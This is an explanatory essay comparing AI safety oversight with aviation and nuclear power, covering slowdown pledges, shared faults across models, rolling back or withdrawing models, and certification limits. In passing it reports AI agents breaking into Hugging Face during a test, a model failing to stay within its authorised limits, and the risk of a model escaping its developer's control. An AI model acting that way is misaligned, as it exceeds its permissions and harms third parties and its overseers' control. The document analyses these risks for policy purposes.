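Company heads disagree about whether to slow AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

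A firm can support a slowdown both sincerely and out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone lets it spend more on safety without falling behind. A voluntary pledge is harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is more fragile when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators could help by checking unreleased models.

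### The case for wider access

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, opposes leaving frontier AI to a few companies. He argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "safety is error correction" and that aviation and medicine improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants universities, companies and public funders to build a shared research centre with enough computing power to work on frontier models.

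The events of 2026 partly support Konwinski, since outsiders noticed both the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' use of a German wiki. But they saw only what the agents did to other people's systems and had no access to the models. Aviation also corrected many errors by pooling data and giving independent investigators access to aircraft and records, without adding manufacturers. Giving outside researchers similar access to AI models would achieve part of what he wants without adding competitors.

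Gan gives another argument for openness. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs would delay publication or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs did publish.

### One fault in many products

A bank's fraud checker and a hospital's note-taking program may rely on the same AI model, even though different companies sell them. A flaw in that model can then affect both at once, as a faulty combination of computer and software affected about 6,000 A320s. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points to a similar danger in how companies distribute updates, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled millions of computers.

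Buying from two developers gives less protection if their models have similar weaknesses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, write the chance that both of two models are unsafe as

λ² + ρλ(1 − λ),

where λ is the chance that either one is unsafe and ρ measures how closely their risks are related. If λ is 10%, the chance that both are unsafe is 1% when the risks are independent, 5.5% when ρ is one-half, and 10% when the models share every weakness.

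Similarity between rival firms' models can also encourage a race to market. Being first is most valuable when the rival's model is safe too, because an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. If the models are alike, a firm whose own model is safe can expect its rival's to be safe as well, so it gains more by going first. But when testing is unreliable, similarity can encourage a firm to wait, because it can learn about its own model by letting its rival release first.

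Developers may share suppliers as well as methods. Test incidents at Meta and Google in 2026 both involved Irregular, an outside contractor. Counting developers would not reveal this connection, because the two companies build separate models, just as counting reactor designs would not have revealed the connection through the Creusot forge. A shared contractor does not prove a shared fault, and investigators would need to know whether both tests used the same software, settings or staff. If they did, the contractor could correct the fault for all its clients at once, but only if it told them about it, which Babcock & Wilcox failed to do before Three Mile Island.

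### Going back to an earlier model

Airlines fixed most of the affected A320s over a weekend by restoring the previous software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could move faster, since it can switch every customer to an older version remotely.

That works only if the older model is free of the fault. A developer that trains successive models on similar data may find the same weakness in several of them. Customers' products may also depend on abilities that the older model lacks. A developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Going back to an old version also cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as data theft.

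Being able to withdraw an AI system can make a developer more willing to release a risky one. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can release its technology now and remove it later if it proves unsafe. Suppose there are two equally important periods, and in each one an unsafe technology would cost the firm four times what a safe one would earn. If the firm could not withdraw the technology, it would release it only if the risk of its being unsafe was below 20%. If it can, it accepts a risk of up to 33%. The release also reveals whether the technology is safe, but the public bears part of the harm if it is not.

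### Who can withdraw a model

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up sales and perhaps some of its lead, but stopping at this stage caused relatively little disruption because no customer had built a product on the model yet.

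Suspending a model already in service, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also affects customers. They can switch developers more easily than an airline can switch from Boeing to Airbus, because they don't have to wait for a factory to build anything, though they may still have to test and adjust their own products.

The other developers would also need enough computing power. If a company that handles 40% of the demand shut down all its models, the rest would have to increase their output by two-thirds to replace it. But a developer that suspends only its newest model can run an older one on the same computers, an option Boeing didn't have during the MAX grounding. AI developers are therefore hardest to replace when a fault also affects their older models, or when a security breach forces them to shut down completely.

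The developer usually decides whether to withdraw a model from service, since no American agency can order it to. A voluntary withdrawal shows that withdrawing a model is practical, but not that anyone could force a developer to do it if it refused.

### Where the comparisons break down

AI developers replace their leading models within months, while airlines fly the same aircraft design for decades. A popular model can still build up experience quickly. By the rule of three, a billion similar tasks without a serious failure would put the risk below about three in a billion per task. But that limit applies only to the same model doing the same kinds of task, so a new model has to build its own record from zero.

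According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and judges software only by its job in a particular aircraft. Engineers describe the conditions in which the software will work, list the hazards, decide what the software must do to avoid them, and then check that it does. The last step is so reliable that Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure in it. The errors come in the earlier steps, as when Boeing designed MCAS without properly dealing with the failure of a single sensor.

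A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer cannot list the hazards in the same way. Engineers also don't understand how the model works well enough to make the final check reliable. A company that builds a particular product with the model can do more, for example by adding a simple, separate program that blocks dangerous actions, but this is much harder for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

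AI can also cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The FAA approves an airliner before it carries passengers, but AI rules that apply only when a company sells a model would not cover this danger. A grounded aircraft cannot crash, but if AI training is paused, an existing model could still escape its developer's control or reach people who would misuse it. Gan therefore separates the danger of having a powerful model from the danger of training a stronger one, and a pause in training stops only the second.

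Nuclear power is a closer comparison here than aviation, because a reactor accident can harm people who never bought its electricity, and the victims of an AI accident may likewise have no connection with the developer. Choi and colleagues calculate the share of the damage a firm would have to pay to align its interests with society's. If users gain $3 from a safe model for every dollar of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay a quarter of the damage. If the catastrophe were large enough, paying that share would bankrupt the firm.

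The older industries also survived their worst accidents and learned from them. Investigators could recover a valve or a cracked pipe and work out what had happened. Barkett and colleagues warn that a severe AI failure might leave no chance to recover and no clear explanation. Developers would then have to learn from smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026. That is harder because people can take each incident that ends without disaster as evidence that the next one will too.
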